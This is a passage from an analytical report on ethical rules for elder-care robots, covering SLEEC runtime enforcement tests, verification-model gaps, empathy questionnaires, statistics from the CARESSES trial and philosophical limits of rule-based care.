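The researchers interviewed four experts one at a time and revised the rules as they went. The experts generally considered the rules correct and effective. One proposed the rule about tiredness. Another helped rework the rule for starting a session, so that if a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks before leaving the door open.

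They also corrected missing or misapplied labels, but the disagreement the paper describes was about whether an exception to a rule on personal data reflects the principle of autonomy. The rule has the robot share a patient's data on request, unless the patient has not consented or the person asking has no right to see it. The researchers had linked this exception to autonomy, and two experts agreed. A third argued that it reflects only a legal requirement, and the researchers accepted that view.

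This does not affect what the robot does, because the executable model contains only conditions and obligations, but it could matter to someone who revises the rule later. If the exception is based on the patient's autonomy, his wishes are a reason to change it, but if it is based on the law, his wishes may not be enough.

All four experts were academics in computer science or related fields who had published on SLEEC methods, so they were well placed to judge whether the rules were clear and logical. The paper reports no objection from them to a robot that encourages a patient with a painful knee, though a nurse or a patient might well have objected.

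### Simulation and a demonstration

The researchers tested the software on 750 cases with random values for the conditions. They worked out in advance what the rules required in each case, and SLEEC@run.time produced the expected obligation every time. The true failure rate for cases generated this way is therefore very probably below about 0.4 per cent.

The result shows that the software applies the rules as written, but it can't show that the rules are good. For example, encouraging Mr Conti counts as a success if he has had no encouragement, even when his knee is sore. The paper still presents the result as evidence that the software enforces ethical principles and always returns the robot to an "ethics-respectful" state. It assumes that the rules are complete and so defines this state as one that triggers no rule.

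The test software also simulated the robot's sensing and its actions. It ran on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with limited computing power, while the enforcement software ran on a workstation connected by wifi. Between a change in the conditions and the arrival of an obligation, the delay was:

| | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Shortest | 63 |
| Average | 76.1 |
| 99 per cent of cases within | 93 |
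| Longest | 104 |

A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters while a patient rests between exercises, but it matters more when a robot is pulling a sleeve, because an arm moving at 20 centimetres a second travels two centimetres in that time. A rule that protects someone from physical force therefore belongs in the robot's motion controller, where it can act faster.

The researchers ran 5,500 more cases on 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses. The time needed to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses takes about four times as long. This is unlikely to be a problem for a care robot, because running 40 rules of two clauses each took 15 milliseconds on average in tests.

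The researchers also put the software on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. ARI displayed an exercise and, when S2 required it, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. This demonstration covered only S2. The ARI version could not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest that S2 begins with.

The evaluation left out much of what would matter to patients. It did not measure whether ARI could recognise a physical problem or how soon a nurse would come, and no patients were asked whether they felt encouraged. The same sentence might cheer up one person and make another feel nagged, and it would count as "encourage the user" in both cases.

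The tests also did not cover a lost connection. If the rules run on another computer and the wifi fails, the robot could continue its session without receiving any obligations. A supplier should make the robot pause and alert staff when it has received nothing from the enforcement software for a few seconds.

### Changing the rules after delivery

Nobody can know all of Mr Conti's preferences before he arrives. After a week, he may tell a nurse that he finds the encouragement childish. SLEEC@run.time keeps the rules separate from the rest of the robot's software, so staff can upload a new set while the robot is working. In the experiments, the researchers loaded each set before testing it, so they did not measure what happens when the rules change during a session.

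Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, connect SLEEC rules to a style of programming in which a program switches between several versions of a behaviour as the situation changes. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms*, work at an earlier stage, using changing norms to guide an AI system as it makes its plans.

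In both SLEEC systems, a person still has to write the new rule. Calinescu and colleagues want robots to do more of this work, and cite a 2025 paper by Partis and others on norm-aware workflow adaptation. The aim is for a robot to change its workflow, the steps it follows to carry out a task, when it picks up a sign that a norm has changed, such as Mr Conti's remark to the nurse. The robot first has to recognise the remark as a lasting request rather than a joke or the result of a bad morning.

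Each change also raises the question of whether the earlier checks still hold. Calinescu and colleagues list keeping those guarantees as an open problem. Part of the answer may already be in the SLEEC language, which allows a rule to contain a constant whose value depends on the user's preferences. Suppose S2 had a constant for the greatest number of encouragements per session. Engineers could check the rule for every value from zero to three before delivery, and Mr Conti could then choose any of them on the spot. Other changes need more work:

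| Change | Who might make it | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new value within a range that engineers have already checked | The patient, at any time | That the robot uses the new value |
| A new exception, such as no encouragement after a bad night | The patient and staff together | Conflicts with other rules, and a set of test cases |
| A new capability, such as noticing pain in his face | The supplier | The model, the detector's error rates and every rule that uses them |

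The first row is important for the patient's dignity. If he finds the robot childish, he shouldn't have to wait for a committee before it stops.

### The model and the real robot

Ribeiro and colleagues say the York method verifies software design models. Such models leave out most of the physical robot, so a verification result can look stronger than it is.

In the dressing robot's RoboChart model, the operation Dress represents only how long dressing takes. When that time is up, the model records that dressing is complete. The model includes no sleeve, stiff elbow or pulling force, so checking it can't establish whether the robot hurts anyone.

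The model produces the event DressingComplete whenever the robot leaves the dressing state, whether or not the user is dressed. The rule meant to protect her from the cold requires DressingComplete within two minutes, so the robot can satisfy it by giving up while she is only partly dressed. Getir Yaman and colleagues correctly report that the model satisfies this rule. To catch the problem, the engineers would need to add a separate event for successful dressing and change the rule to require that event instead.

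Some parts of the model are assumptions about the outside world. For example, the one-minute limit on support calls covers dialling and making the connection, which the robot does not fully control. Engineers can generate code automatically from a verified model, as Calinescu and colleagues point out, but that code cannot guarantee that the operator answers.

The model also treats every measure as correct. Real detectors make mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of detectors a rule relies on. S2 has four conditions, so if the robot read each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all four right in only about 81 per cent of cases (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Some of these errors would change the outcome. For example, if the camera missed two of Mr Conti's ten leg raises, the robot would urge him to finish a set he had just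 completed.

Runtime enforcement does not remove this problem, because SLEEC@run.time gets its conditions from the robot's own sensors. If the robot mistakes a wince for a smile, the enforcement software receives the same error and applies the wrong clause. Engineers can still test how much harm an error would do by giving the robot a false reading for one condition at a time and checking whether it asks a needless question or fails to call the nurse.

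Speech is harder to check in this way because a single event can cover almost anything the robot says. The event "encourage the user" does not specify any words, so a robot with a language model could tell Mr Conti either "Six already, just four to go" or "You have only done six", and its log would record the same event.

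## Testing with residents and carers

A robot can wait for a resident's consent, close the curtains and fetch the nurse on time, and still seem cold to the resident. Engineers can verify the timing and the curtains from logs and models. But to find out whether the rules lead to respectful care, someone has to ask the residents who use the robot or watch how they react to it.

### The same tea, made warmly and coldly

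Besser, Zeigler-Hill and Mazuz (2026), in *Reflecting the Self*, tested how much a robot's manner matters when its task stays the same. They recruited 637 older people in Israel with no diagnosed cognitive impairment, and analysed 527 after excluding those with careless or extreme answers. Each participant watched one of two AI-generated videos, assigned at random and about 72 seconds long, in which a robot called Novi helps someone of the participant's own sex prepare tea. Participants had to imagine themselves in that person's place.

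In one video, Novi speaks gently, keeps eye contact and says, "I can see your hands are trembling a little". In the other, it looks away and says in a flat voice, "Acknowledged. Preparing tea." A test that checked only whether the robot helped with the tea would pass both versions.

The viewers then rated six statements about feeling noticed and valued, such as "The robot seemed to value me as an individual". The warm robot scored about 0.68 standard deviations higher than the cold one (95 per cent interval 0.52 to 0.84), so its average viewer felt more recognised than roughly three quarters of the cold robot's viewers. Viewers of the warm robot also found it more likeable and more human, but not more intelligent or safer, and they were no keener to use it.

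Besser and colleagues suggest that a warm manner has drawbacks as well as benefits. In their statistical model, feeling recognised raises people's intention to use the warm robot by about 0.23 standard deviations (0.68 × 0.34), while everything else about its manner lowers it by about 0.28, so the two effects nearly cancel out. These separate estimates are less certain than the overall comparison between videos, because the researchers could control which video people watched but not whether they felt recognised.

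Viewers who tend to be competitive and defensive felt less recognised by the warm robot than other viewers did, and slightly more recognised by the cold one. Besser and colleagues therefore recommend a neutral but respectful manner as a reasonable default, with more warmth for those who choose it. That seems right, because a woman who is embarrassed by her tremor may not want a robot to mention it.

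The experiment compared warmth with coldness and had no merely polite version, so it probably overstates what warmth would add to a well-mannered robot. Participants watched a video about tea, so the experiment did not test how people respond to physical care, such as having a sleeve pulled over a sore shoulder. It also changed the voice, gaze and words together. In *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior*, Yueh, Lin and Lin (2026) varied a robot's facial expression and interaction style independently with older adults, which makes it possible to separate their effects.

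### Questionnaires about empathy

Researchers have several questionnaires for rating how empathic a robot seems, including the Robot's Perceived Empathy (RoPE) scale from 2019. According to *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023), a survey of the field, RoPE has 18 questions, and its two main parts cover whether the robot understands the user's feelings and whether it responds to them. HRI Scale Database's *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)* (2024) lists 16 items. The difference may be the filler questions mentioned in the survey.

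The database lists RoPE as having no reported test of reliability or validity. A reliable questionnaire gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers often report only Cronbach's alpha, which is usually between 0 and 1 and is higher when people's answers to different items rise and fall together. A high alpha is weak evidence of validity, because people who like the robot's face may give it higher ratings on every item.

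*The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, a randomised trial of a simulated health care conversation, shows how researchers improvise measures of empathy. It combined a friendship questionnaire with one that patients use to rate clinicians. Alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.82 and rose to 0.89 when the researchers dropped the statement "I think Nao had fun during this interaction" (Nao is the robot). Dropping it was sensible because a robot can be considerate without having fun, but the higher alpha does not show that the remaining statements measure consideration.

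The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS) is a newer questionnaire designed from the start for rating machines. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) describes an experiment that used it alongside questions about closeness, trust and how attentive the robot seemed. A supplier could do the same, because a robot may score well on attention and badly on trust.

Results are hard to combine because so many questionnaires are in use. *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy*, a review of research on empathy and humanoid robots, found low-quality evidence and could not pool the studies because their definitions and measures differed too much.

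Older people need particular attention when researchers validate a questionnaire. *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a systematic review, includes one that 720 older adults completed, 125 of them twice. That questionnaire covers what people need from a robot, but not whether the robot treats them kindly.

Long or awkward questions are especially hard for people with dementia. *Connection Coordination Rapport CCR Scale* (2025) criticises a widely used family of rapport scales for reversed items such as "I tried to communicate coldness rather than warmth". Someone with a poor memory could easily agree with such a sentence by mistake. Asking one short question straight after dressing would be better.

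Translation can also change a questionnaire. Besser and colleagues had theirs translated into Hebrew and back to check the meaning. This is a good start, but it can't show that a score of 5 means the same in both languages. A European Portuguese version of another robot questionnaire was shorter than the original, and its scores were not very stable over two weeks.

### Asking whether a robot is culturally competent

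The CARESSES project had its own questionnaire, CCATool-Robotics, adapted from an existing health care tool. It measures how older adults perceive the robot's cultural awareness, knowledge, sensitivity and competence (Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues, 2020, *The CARESSES study protocol*). Residents answered it in an interview after one week with the robot and again after two. Each of the four parts is worth up to 7 points, so the total runs from 0 to 28.

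The trial paper reports alpha for its health and loneliness questionnaires but not for this one. It also has little evidence on whether the scores mean the same in English and Japanese, since only three Japanese residents completed the trial. The Indian residents lived in England and answered in English.

One way to validate such a measure is to give some people a robot that gets their culture wrong and check whether it scores lower. The trial included a mild version of this test. Its control robot might greet an English resident with a bow and ask about sumo wrestling, yet residents gave it 19.5 out of 28 after the first week, compared with 20.8 for the robot adapted to their culture. Perhaps the residents were being polite or didn't mind the bow. The questionnaire may also be too insensitive to pick up the difference between the robots.

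### When a resident cannot answer

The trial excluded people with moderate or severe cognitive impairment, so it cannot show whether CCATool-Robotics works for them. A carer can observe residents who cannot answer questions reliably.

*Socially assistive robotics and older family caregivers of young adults*, a pilot study with the Pepper robot, asked young adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities and their family carers to rate the young adults' engagement from 0 to 5. Both groups also rated nine statements about feeling understood and cared for. Collecting both sets of ratings lets researchers see where they differ. However, a high engagement rating does not necessarily mean that the person likes the robot, because people can also be fully engaged with a robot that annoys them.

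For dressing, a carer could record observable behaviour, such as whether the resident reaches for the garment, pulls away, cries out or relaxes afterwards. A carer who knows the resident can also tell a new grimace from one she makes every morning. The carer should watch some sessions with a human helper too, because the resident may resist being dressed by anyone.

Two carers should watch the same sessions separately, so that the supplier can check whether they see the same thing. Simple agreement is misleading when resistance is rare. Suppose they watch 50 sessions. They agree that she resisted in one and that she did not in 44, and they disagree about the other five. That is 90 per cent agreement. But if one carer reported resistance in four sessions and the other in three, they would agree about 87 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

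κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these carers need clearer instructions before anyone relies on their notes.

A supplier can also have a language model rate each reply in the transcripts for respect. This is cheap enough to do for thousands of replies, including those in languages that nobody on the team speaks. To validate the ratings, the supplier has to compare them with ratings from residents who heard the same replies. If residents accept 90 replies out of 100, a model that accepts everything agrees with them 90 per cent of the time but misses all ten that they disliked. The supplier should therefore report how many of the disliked replies the model flags, separately for each language.

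Because the model reads only the words, it is best used to remove obviously bad replies before any resident hears them.

### The CARESSES trial

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their trial in 2019, in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. They assigned residents at random to three groups, balancing the numbers of men and women:

- The experimental group had a Pepper robot with the full CARESSES software, which started from the customs of the resident's culture.
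- Control group 1 had a Pepper with a more limited version that did not know the resident's culture beforehand.
- Control group 2 had their usual care and no robot.

Each resident with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, and the first session included training. Residents could use the robot as little as they liked. They talked to it, played games, watched videos, listened to music and called relatives. They did not know which version they had.

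Staff nominated 134 residents, and 111 passed the screening. The researchers ruled out 12 more, mainly because of memory problems. Forty-five of the remaining 99 agreed to take part, and the most common reason for declining was tiredness. Ten of the 45 dropped out before the start, and two left after one or two sessions with the control robot.

That left 33 people: 15 English, 15 Indian and three Japanese. The planned number was 45, with 15 from each culture. The table gives average scores at the start and after two weeks, except that the first cultural competence score is from the end of week one.

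| | Full CARESSES robot (12 people) | Control robot (11) | Usual care (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional well-being (0–100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Mental health total (0–100) | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Physical health total (0–100) | 57.2 → 53.9 | 59.1 → 55.1 | 61.7 → 62.6 |
| Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
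| Perceived cultural competence (0–28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | |

The main positive result is for emotional well-being. After adjusting for starting scores, the full robot group differed significantly from the usual care group (F = 6.614, p = 0.019, partial η² = 0.258), as did the two robot groups combined (F = 5.128, p = 0.031, partial η² = 0.146). Partial η² is the share of the remaining variation in scores that goes with the group a person was in, so 0.258 is a large effect if it is real. Changes in loneliness and physical health were not significant.

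The paper gives no confidence intervals, but it contains enough to estimate one. The full-robot and usual-care groups started almost level, so their gap at the end, 21.7 points, is close to the adjusted gap. With two groups, F is the square of the t statistic, which gives t = √6.614 ≈ 2.57 and a standard error of about 21.7 ÷ 2.57 ≈ 8.4 points. The 95 per cent interval is then

21.7 ± 2.09 × 8.4, or about 4 to 39 points

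The true benefit could therefore be enormous or barely noticeable.

Multiple testing is also a problem, because Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the full robot with usual care on 12 outcomes. If no outcome had really differed and the tests had been independent, the chance of at least one significant result (p < 0.05) would have been 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). The outcomes overlap, so the real chance is lower, but a p-value of 0.019 would not be significant after a standard correction for 12 tests.

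### The effect of a robot and the effect of culture

Comparing either robot with usual care tests the effect of having a robot. Most of the 21.7-point gap came from a 15-point fall in the usual-care group's well-being, while the full-robot group's rose by six points. The spread of scores in the usual-care group also more than doubled, so a few very unhappy people may have pulled down the average. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have been disappointed to see others get a robot.

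The residents with robots also got more human attention, including a training session and researchers nearby who could help. The comparison would have been fairer if the third group had received a tablet with the same music, games and video calls, and as many visits.

Comparing the full robot with the control robot comes closer to testing the effect of cultural competence, and the trial found no significant difference between them. The results closest to significance were for mental health (p = 0.065) and for how far emotional problems limited people's usual activities (p = 0.066). The mental health result is unclear because the text gives F = 3.836 for the full robot against the control robot, but a table gives the same figure for the full robot against usual care.

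After two weeks, residents rated the full robot 1.15 points out of 28 higher for cultural competence than the control robot. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, is roughly −1.9 to 4.2, so the control robot could have been the better one. A trial would need roughly 145 residents with each robot to reliably detect a true difference of 1.15 points.

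A bigger trial would also need a better control. The control robot lacked a cultural profile, but it also had a smaller knowledge base, so residents might have preferred the full robot because it had more to talk about. Both robots adapted to the individual in the second week. The trial therefore tested how much a cultural starting point adds to a robot that learns about the person anyway, which may not be much.

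### What the university announced

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the results "cautiously" support the use of such robots as a supplement to care, and ask for larger and longer trials. The press release was bolder. University of Bedfordshire's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) came out seven months before the paper:

| Press release | Trial paper |
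|---|---|
| Users of the culturally competent robot had a significant improvement in mental health | Their own scores did not rise significantly; the significant result was the comparison with usual care, where scores fell |
| There was a small but positive impact on loneliness | The difference was not significant |
| The experimental robot was more culturally competent to users | It scored slightly higher, by an amount that chance could easily explain |

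The release mentions limitations, including technical problems and complaints from residents that were probably due to poor speech recognition. But it quotes Chris Papadopoulos, who led the evaluation, as saying of poor mental health and loneliness, "we have demonstrated that robots can help alleviate these". A trial with 33 people is too small to demonstrate that, and the protocol had already said the results would be preliminary for this reason.

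The release also claims that attitudes towards robots improved significantly, a result the trial paper does not report. The book chapter *The CARESSES trial and results* (Papadopoulos, 2022) covers attitudes and user satisfaction.

The difference matters because care homes are more likely to read a press release than a table of F values. In the same release, the chairman of Advinia Health Care announced that the company was working to bring the robot into routine care. Advinia was a partner in the research and owned most of the English homes in the trial.

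### Eighteen residents out of twenty

Small numbers cause the same trouble when a supplier has to show that its robot is good enough. Suppose the requirement is that at least 80 per cent of residents feel respected by the robot. If the supplier asks 20 residents and 18 say they do, the result is 90 per cent, which appears to meet the requirement.

But the 20 are only a sample of the people who will use the robot. Let *p* be the true share of residents who feel respected. The lower end of the 95 per cent interval is the value of *p* at which 18 or more yeses would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time:

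190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰ = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 yeses. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.68. The same reasoning for 18 or fewer yeses gives an upper end of about 0.99. The true share could be from about 68 to 99 per cent, so the supplier has not demonstrated 80 per cent. If exactly 80 per cent of residents found a robot respectful, it would still get 18 or more yeses about one time in five.

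| Yeses | Share | 95% interval | Has the supplier shown at least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% | No |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% | Yes |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78–97% | No |
| 63 of 70 | 90% | 81–96% | Yes |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82–95% | Yes |

With 20 residents, only a perfect result is enough. If nine in ten say yes, the supplier needs about 70.

A test needs more residents if they all live in a few homes, because residents of one home share the same staff and may influence each other. For groups of *m* people whose answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten residents in each of seven homes and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 70 answers give about as much information as 37 independent ones.

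The calculation depends on which people the requirement covers. If a home has 20 residents and wants to know only whether those 20 feel respected today, 18 yeses are a complete answer and no interval is needed. The earlier example of a minimum rating from at least 16 of 20 residents works the same way. A supplier that wants to sell the robot to other homes does need an interval, because it is making a claim about people it has not asked.

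The test results should also show who did not answer. If 30 residents used the robot and ten could not or would not reply, the 18 who said yes are only 60 per cent of its users. Testers should also talk to the two who said no, especially if they are the only two Hindus in the home.

### Why ratings come out too high

All of this assumes that a resident who says yes means it. In *Let's make up a story*, a study of a storytelling robot, older adults warmly returned the robot's greeting and complimented it, one calling it "a cute little person". People who are this polite to a robot may also be too polite to criticise it, particularly if the interviewer helped to set it up.

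A simple model shows how much this could matter. If a fraction *g* of the residents who do not feel respected say yes anyway, the share of yeses is

*p* + *g*(1 − *p*)

If 90 per cent of residents say they are satisfied, but half of the dissatisfied residents say so out of politeness, only 80 per cent are actually satisfied. If two thirds of the dissatisfied residents do this, the figure is 70 per cent. Asking more residents does not correct the error, because the larger sample contains the same proportion of polite people.

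Residents can complain more easily when asked "Did the robot do anything this week that you'd rather it hadn't?" than when asked "Did you feel respected?" It also helps if the interviewer comes from outside the home and the company. The supplier can also let residents try two versions of the robot and choose one, because politeness towards robots in general would not favour either version. Residents' behaviour is informative too. If a woman calls the robot lovely but waits 40 minutes for a human carer, that is fairly clear evidence that she prefers the carer's help.

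Novelty is another reason for caution. The residents who met the storytelling robot were curious about its age, its name and where it came from, but people soon run out of such questions. In the CARESSES trial, ratings of cultural competence rose in the second week, so novelty had not visibly worn off. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the residents may have been learning how to use the system, and do not know whether the benefit would last beyond two weeks. The six months required in China's pilot scheme are more realistic for a robot that may help someone dress every morning for years.

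Finally, a supplier that knows the questions can design the robot to score well on them. One of Besser and colleagues' six statements is that the robot seemed to notice the person's emotional state. The easiest way to raise that score is to have the robot say "I can see that you're upset" whenever it detects distress, which many residents would find tiresome. A supplier that uses a language model to rate replies can make the same mistake faster, by adjusting the robot until the model rates its replies highly.

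To prevent this, the home can withhold some of the questions from the supplier and change them between trials. It should also let residents answer in their own words, as *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* recommends for robot research in general. For example, a resident who rates the robot 6 out of 7 for kindness may add that she wishes it would stop mentioning her hands.

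## What rules leave out of care

The supplier can turn the resident's wish that the robot would stop mentioning her hands into a new rule, and the robot could be following it by tomorrow. Some critics of care robots think no number of such corrections would be enough, because parts of care do not fit into rules. Their arguments concern attention, exceptions, the proxies that rules use for values, and the relationship between a carer and the person receiving care.

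### Attention in the moment

The SLEEC researchers grant the critics a good deal here. Townsend and colleagues write that a robot can show the outward side of care but has no capacity for empathy in any real sense, which is why they look for empathy in the designers. Sharkey and Sharkey (2014), in *Machines will spoon-feed us in our dotage, but can they care?*, make the same point about touch: a robot may be able to hold your hand, but it cannot empathise. A critic can build on this in three steps:

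1. Good care depends on noticing how things are for this person now, and responding to that.
2. A designer can write responses only to situations that she has imagined beforehand.
3. A robot that follows her rules will therefore miss whatever she did not imagine, however much she cared.

Suppose a resident keeps her left hand closed when the robot holds out a sleeve. Her regular carer would notice the fist, remember how thin her fingers have become, guess that she is holding her wedding ring to keep it from falling off, and find a chain for it. The robot detects resistance, stops and asks whether anything hurts. When she says no, it offers to wait, carry on or call somebody.

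That is a decent response, and it would be just as decent if she had a sore wrist or was in a bad mood. Designers' foresight can substitute for attention when one cautious response suits every likely cause, but not when the right response depends on the cause, because nothing in "stop and ask" leads to a chain.

The second step of the argument is weaker than it used to be. A robot that combines a camera with a language model might notice the fist and ask what she is holding, even though nobody wrote a rule about rings. Designers can also keep paying attention after delivery, for example by watching a few dressing sessions every month. Better engineering could therefore reduce the loss of understanding, but neither engineering nor rules would add shared feeling.

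To test how well designers can anticipate such situations, a home could ask its carers to write 20 small situations like the one with the ring and not show them to the designers. An actor would play the resident, and observers would record whether the robot noticed that something was different, avoided harm, and fetched help when it couldn't handle the situation. The resident's regular carer and an agency carer on a first shift should face the same 20 situations. The agency carer is included because a kind person who doesn't know the resident might also miss the ring.

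### Exceptions to exceptions

The curtain rule has an exception for when the user is undressed, and that exception has its own exception for when the user is highly distressed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives this pattern as the main motive for moral particularism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of the particular combination of features in the situation, and never because of a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines generalists as those who hold that principles give the best understanding of morality.

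Particularists can allow principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of their view treats principles as crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need and that might even lead her into error. Particularists also hold that the same feature can count for an act in one situation and against it in another. If a resident laughs while the robot pulls on her sock, she may be enjoying a joke, which is a reason to carry on, or she may be ticklish and hate it, so no fixed number of points for laughter would be right in both cases.

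If this is correct, a robot with a finite list of rules will sometimes treat people wrongly, and lengthening the list will not fix this. But *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) raises a difficulty for this view, which is that an enormous range of considerations could turn out to be reasons. A carer could not think about all of them, including the colour of the walls, before helping someone dress. People evidently start from a short list of what usually matters.

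The philosopher John Horty offers a position between the two, and Townsend and colleagues draw on it. He treats reasons as defaults, conclusions that hold unless something interferes. Thomason, in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's 2012 book, explains the logic behind this. A set of defaults can produce several "extensions", each of which uses as many of the defaults as can hold together. Take two defaults for the robot:

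- If she asks for the curtains to be open, open them.
- If she is undressed, keep them shut.

When she is undressed and asks, the robot cannot apply both defaults, so there are two extensions. What it ought to do depends on how somebody reads them and whether one default has priority:

| Reading or priority | What the robot ought to do |
|---|---|
| No priority, and any one extension is enough for a duty | Open the curtains, and also keep them shut |
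| No priority, and a duty needs the support of every extension | Nothing in particular about the curtains |
| Privacy has priority | Keep them shut |
| Her distress gives her request priority | Open them |

The first two rows are respectable positions in the philosophy of moral conflict, but a robot standing at the window can't use either. Thomason similarly argues that agents in general have to choose one specific plan, and that whatever several plans share is unlikely to be a plan itself.

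The robot therefore needs priorities. In an earlier paper, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty uses further defaults to set them, so distress could reverse the ranking of privacy and the request without a chain of "unless" clauses. Someone still has to recognize that distress should reverse the ranking. Townsend and colleagues report that Horty thinks a principled understanding of ethics depends on an understanding that cannot itself be a matter of principles. On that view, a SLEEC robot follows rules that result from people's moral understanding but does not have that understanding itself.

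Generalists such as Ridge and McKeever (2006) reply, in *Principled Ethics*, by defending generalism as a "regulative ideal", something to aim for. Townsend and colleagues describe Ridge and McKeever's kind of principle as complete because it refers to all the relevant known defeaters at once. For the curtains, it might read: "If she asks and nothing else in the situation defeats the request, open them." This may well be true, but it doesn't help an engineer, because the robot would have to detect whether anything else defeats the request, and building that detector is as hard as listing the exceptions.

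Human carers follow protocols too, but they can depart from one on the spot when they see that following it would be absurd. A robot can depart from a rule only if its designers gave it a way to do so. Calinescu and colleagues propose rules that staff can revise or temporarily override, which helps if someone is there to notice the problem.

It is also hard to tell when a rule needs revising. Suppose a resident waves her hand impatiently on nine mornings out of 30 when the robot asks before each garment. Those mornings could be exceptions to a good rule or evidence that the rule is bad. Thomason doubts that anybody has a good account of how a case that counts against a default rule differs from one that is merely an exception to it.

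*Moral Principles as Generics* (2023) compares moral principles with generics, which are sentences that stay true despite exceptions and do not specify how many exceptions to expect. People accept "Ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1 per cent of ticks do, but reject "Books are paperbacks", although most books are, so counting cases will not settle whether a generic is true. If "Ask before you dress somebody" is a generic, it could be right even for a woman who dismisses the question every morning.

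*Moral Principles as Generics* also cites work by Lerner and Leslie that suggests it is better to ask whether the principle still best explains the cases. If she waves only on cold mornings, her having a say still explains why the robot should ask, and cold mornings are an exception. If she finds the questions patronising in any weather, the rule is wrong about what respecting her involves, and the home should replace it.

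Psychologists have found that people who accept a generic, such as "stealing is wrong", tend to slide into accepting the universal version, "stealing is always wrong". A rule written into software without exceptions also becomes universal, because the software applies it every time its trigger occurs. Groups that write rules for a robot could guard against this by asking how often they expect each rule to be wrong in the particular house where the robot will work.

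After delivery, the home can estimate how many surprises remain. Both Townsend and colleagues and Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing's remark of 1950 that nobody can produce rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Turing accepted that point but denied that it shows any deep difference between people and machines. He and his colleague I. J. Good also devised an estimate that suits the problem. If staff sort *N* dressing sessions by what happened in them, and *n*₁ kinds of event occurred exactly once, the chance that the next session brings something entirely new is roughly

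*n*₁ ÷ *N*

If 12 kinds of event occurred only once in 200 sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is 6 per cent, so a robot that dresses somebody every day would meet one about twice a month. The figure should fall as the home records more sessions, though it also depends on how finely staff sort the events. If it is still 6 per cent after a year, the robot should not dress that person without a carer within call.

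### When a yes stands in for a choice

Townsend and colleagues describe autonomy as a person's effective capacity to make decisions that matter to her own life. The robot can't detect this capacity, so it asks for assent and records a yes. A critic may fear that the recorded yes will gradually replace autonomy as the goal. Goodhart's law, from economics, describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

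This can happen without any bad intentions. The supplier reports the share of sessions with a recorded yes, and the home asks for a higher share because undressed residents miss breakfast. An engineer changes "Would you like to get dressed now, later or not today?" to "Shall we get you nice and warm?", and more people say yes. Then somebody has the robot ask again after a refusal. If a tired woman has a 30 per cent chance of giving in each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that she has given in by the third request is

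1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

The log contains a yes before the first touch, so the robot has met its requirement, but the woman has had less say than she did before the improvements.

Townsend and colleagues write that rules about privacy, which act as proxies for the principle, give practical substance to certain key features of it and may leave out the rest. A proxy can miss a lot, as when the ALMI robot's fall rule treated an unconscious woman's silence as a refusal of help. Timing is another weakness, because Calinescu and colleagues describe consent as needing renewal only over days or weeks. That may be true of sharing data with a doctor, but it is far too slow when a robot is helping someone with a sleeve.

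The best defence of proxies is that they can serve as a minimum. Dressing somebody without a yes is nearly always wrong, even though dressing her with a yes may be wrong too. The home then needs other evidence, preferably of kinds that do not all improve when the robot gets pushier:

| Evidence kept beside the yes | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Every refusal, and how many times the robot asked | Wearing her down |
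| The exact words of the question | Leading questions |
| How often her answer changed the clothes or the time | A choice with no effect |
| Whether a human carer was available instead | A yes for want of an alternative |

Refusals are especially informative. Suppose a resident used to refuse her human carers one morning in ten, and the robot then records 60 mornings without a refusal. If nothing had changed, the chance of such a run would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about one in 560. The robot may give her more time than the carers did, or it may no longer detect her refusals. The home should therefore treat a perfect record as a reason to visit her, even though a supplier would probably advertise it as a success.

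To test for displacement, the home could spend two weeks offering "now, later or not today" on half the mornings, chosen at random. If refusals rise sharply on those mornings, when refusing is easier, many of the earlier yeses were poor evidence of consent.

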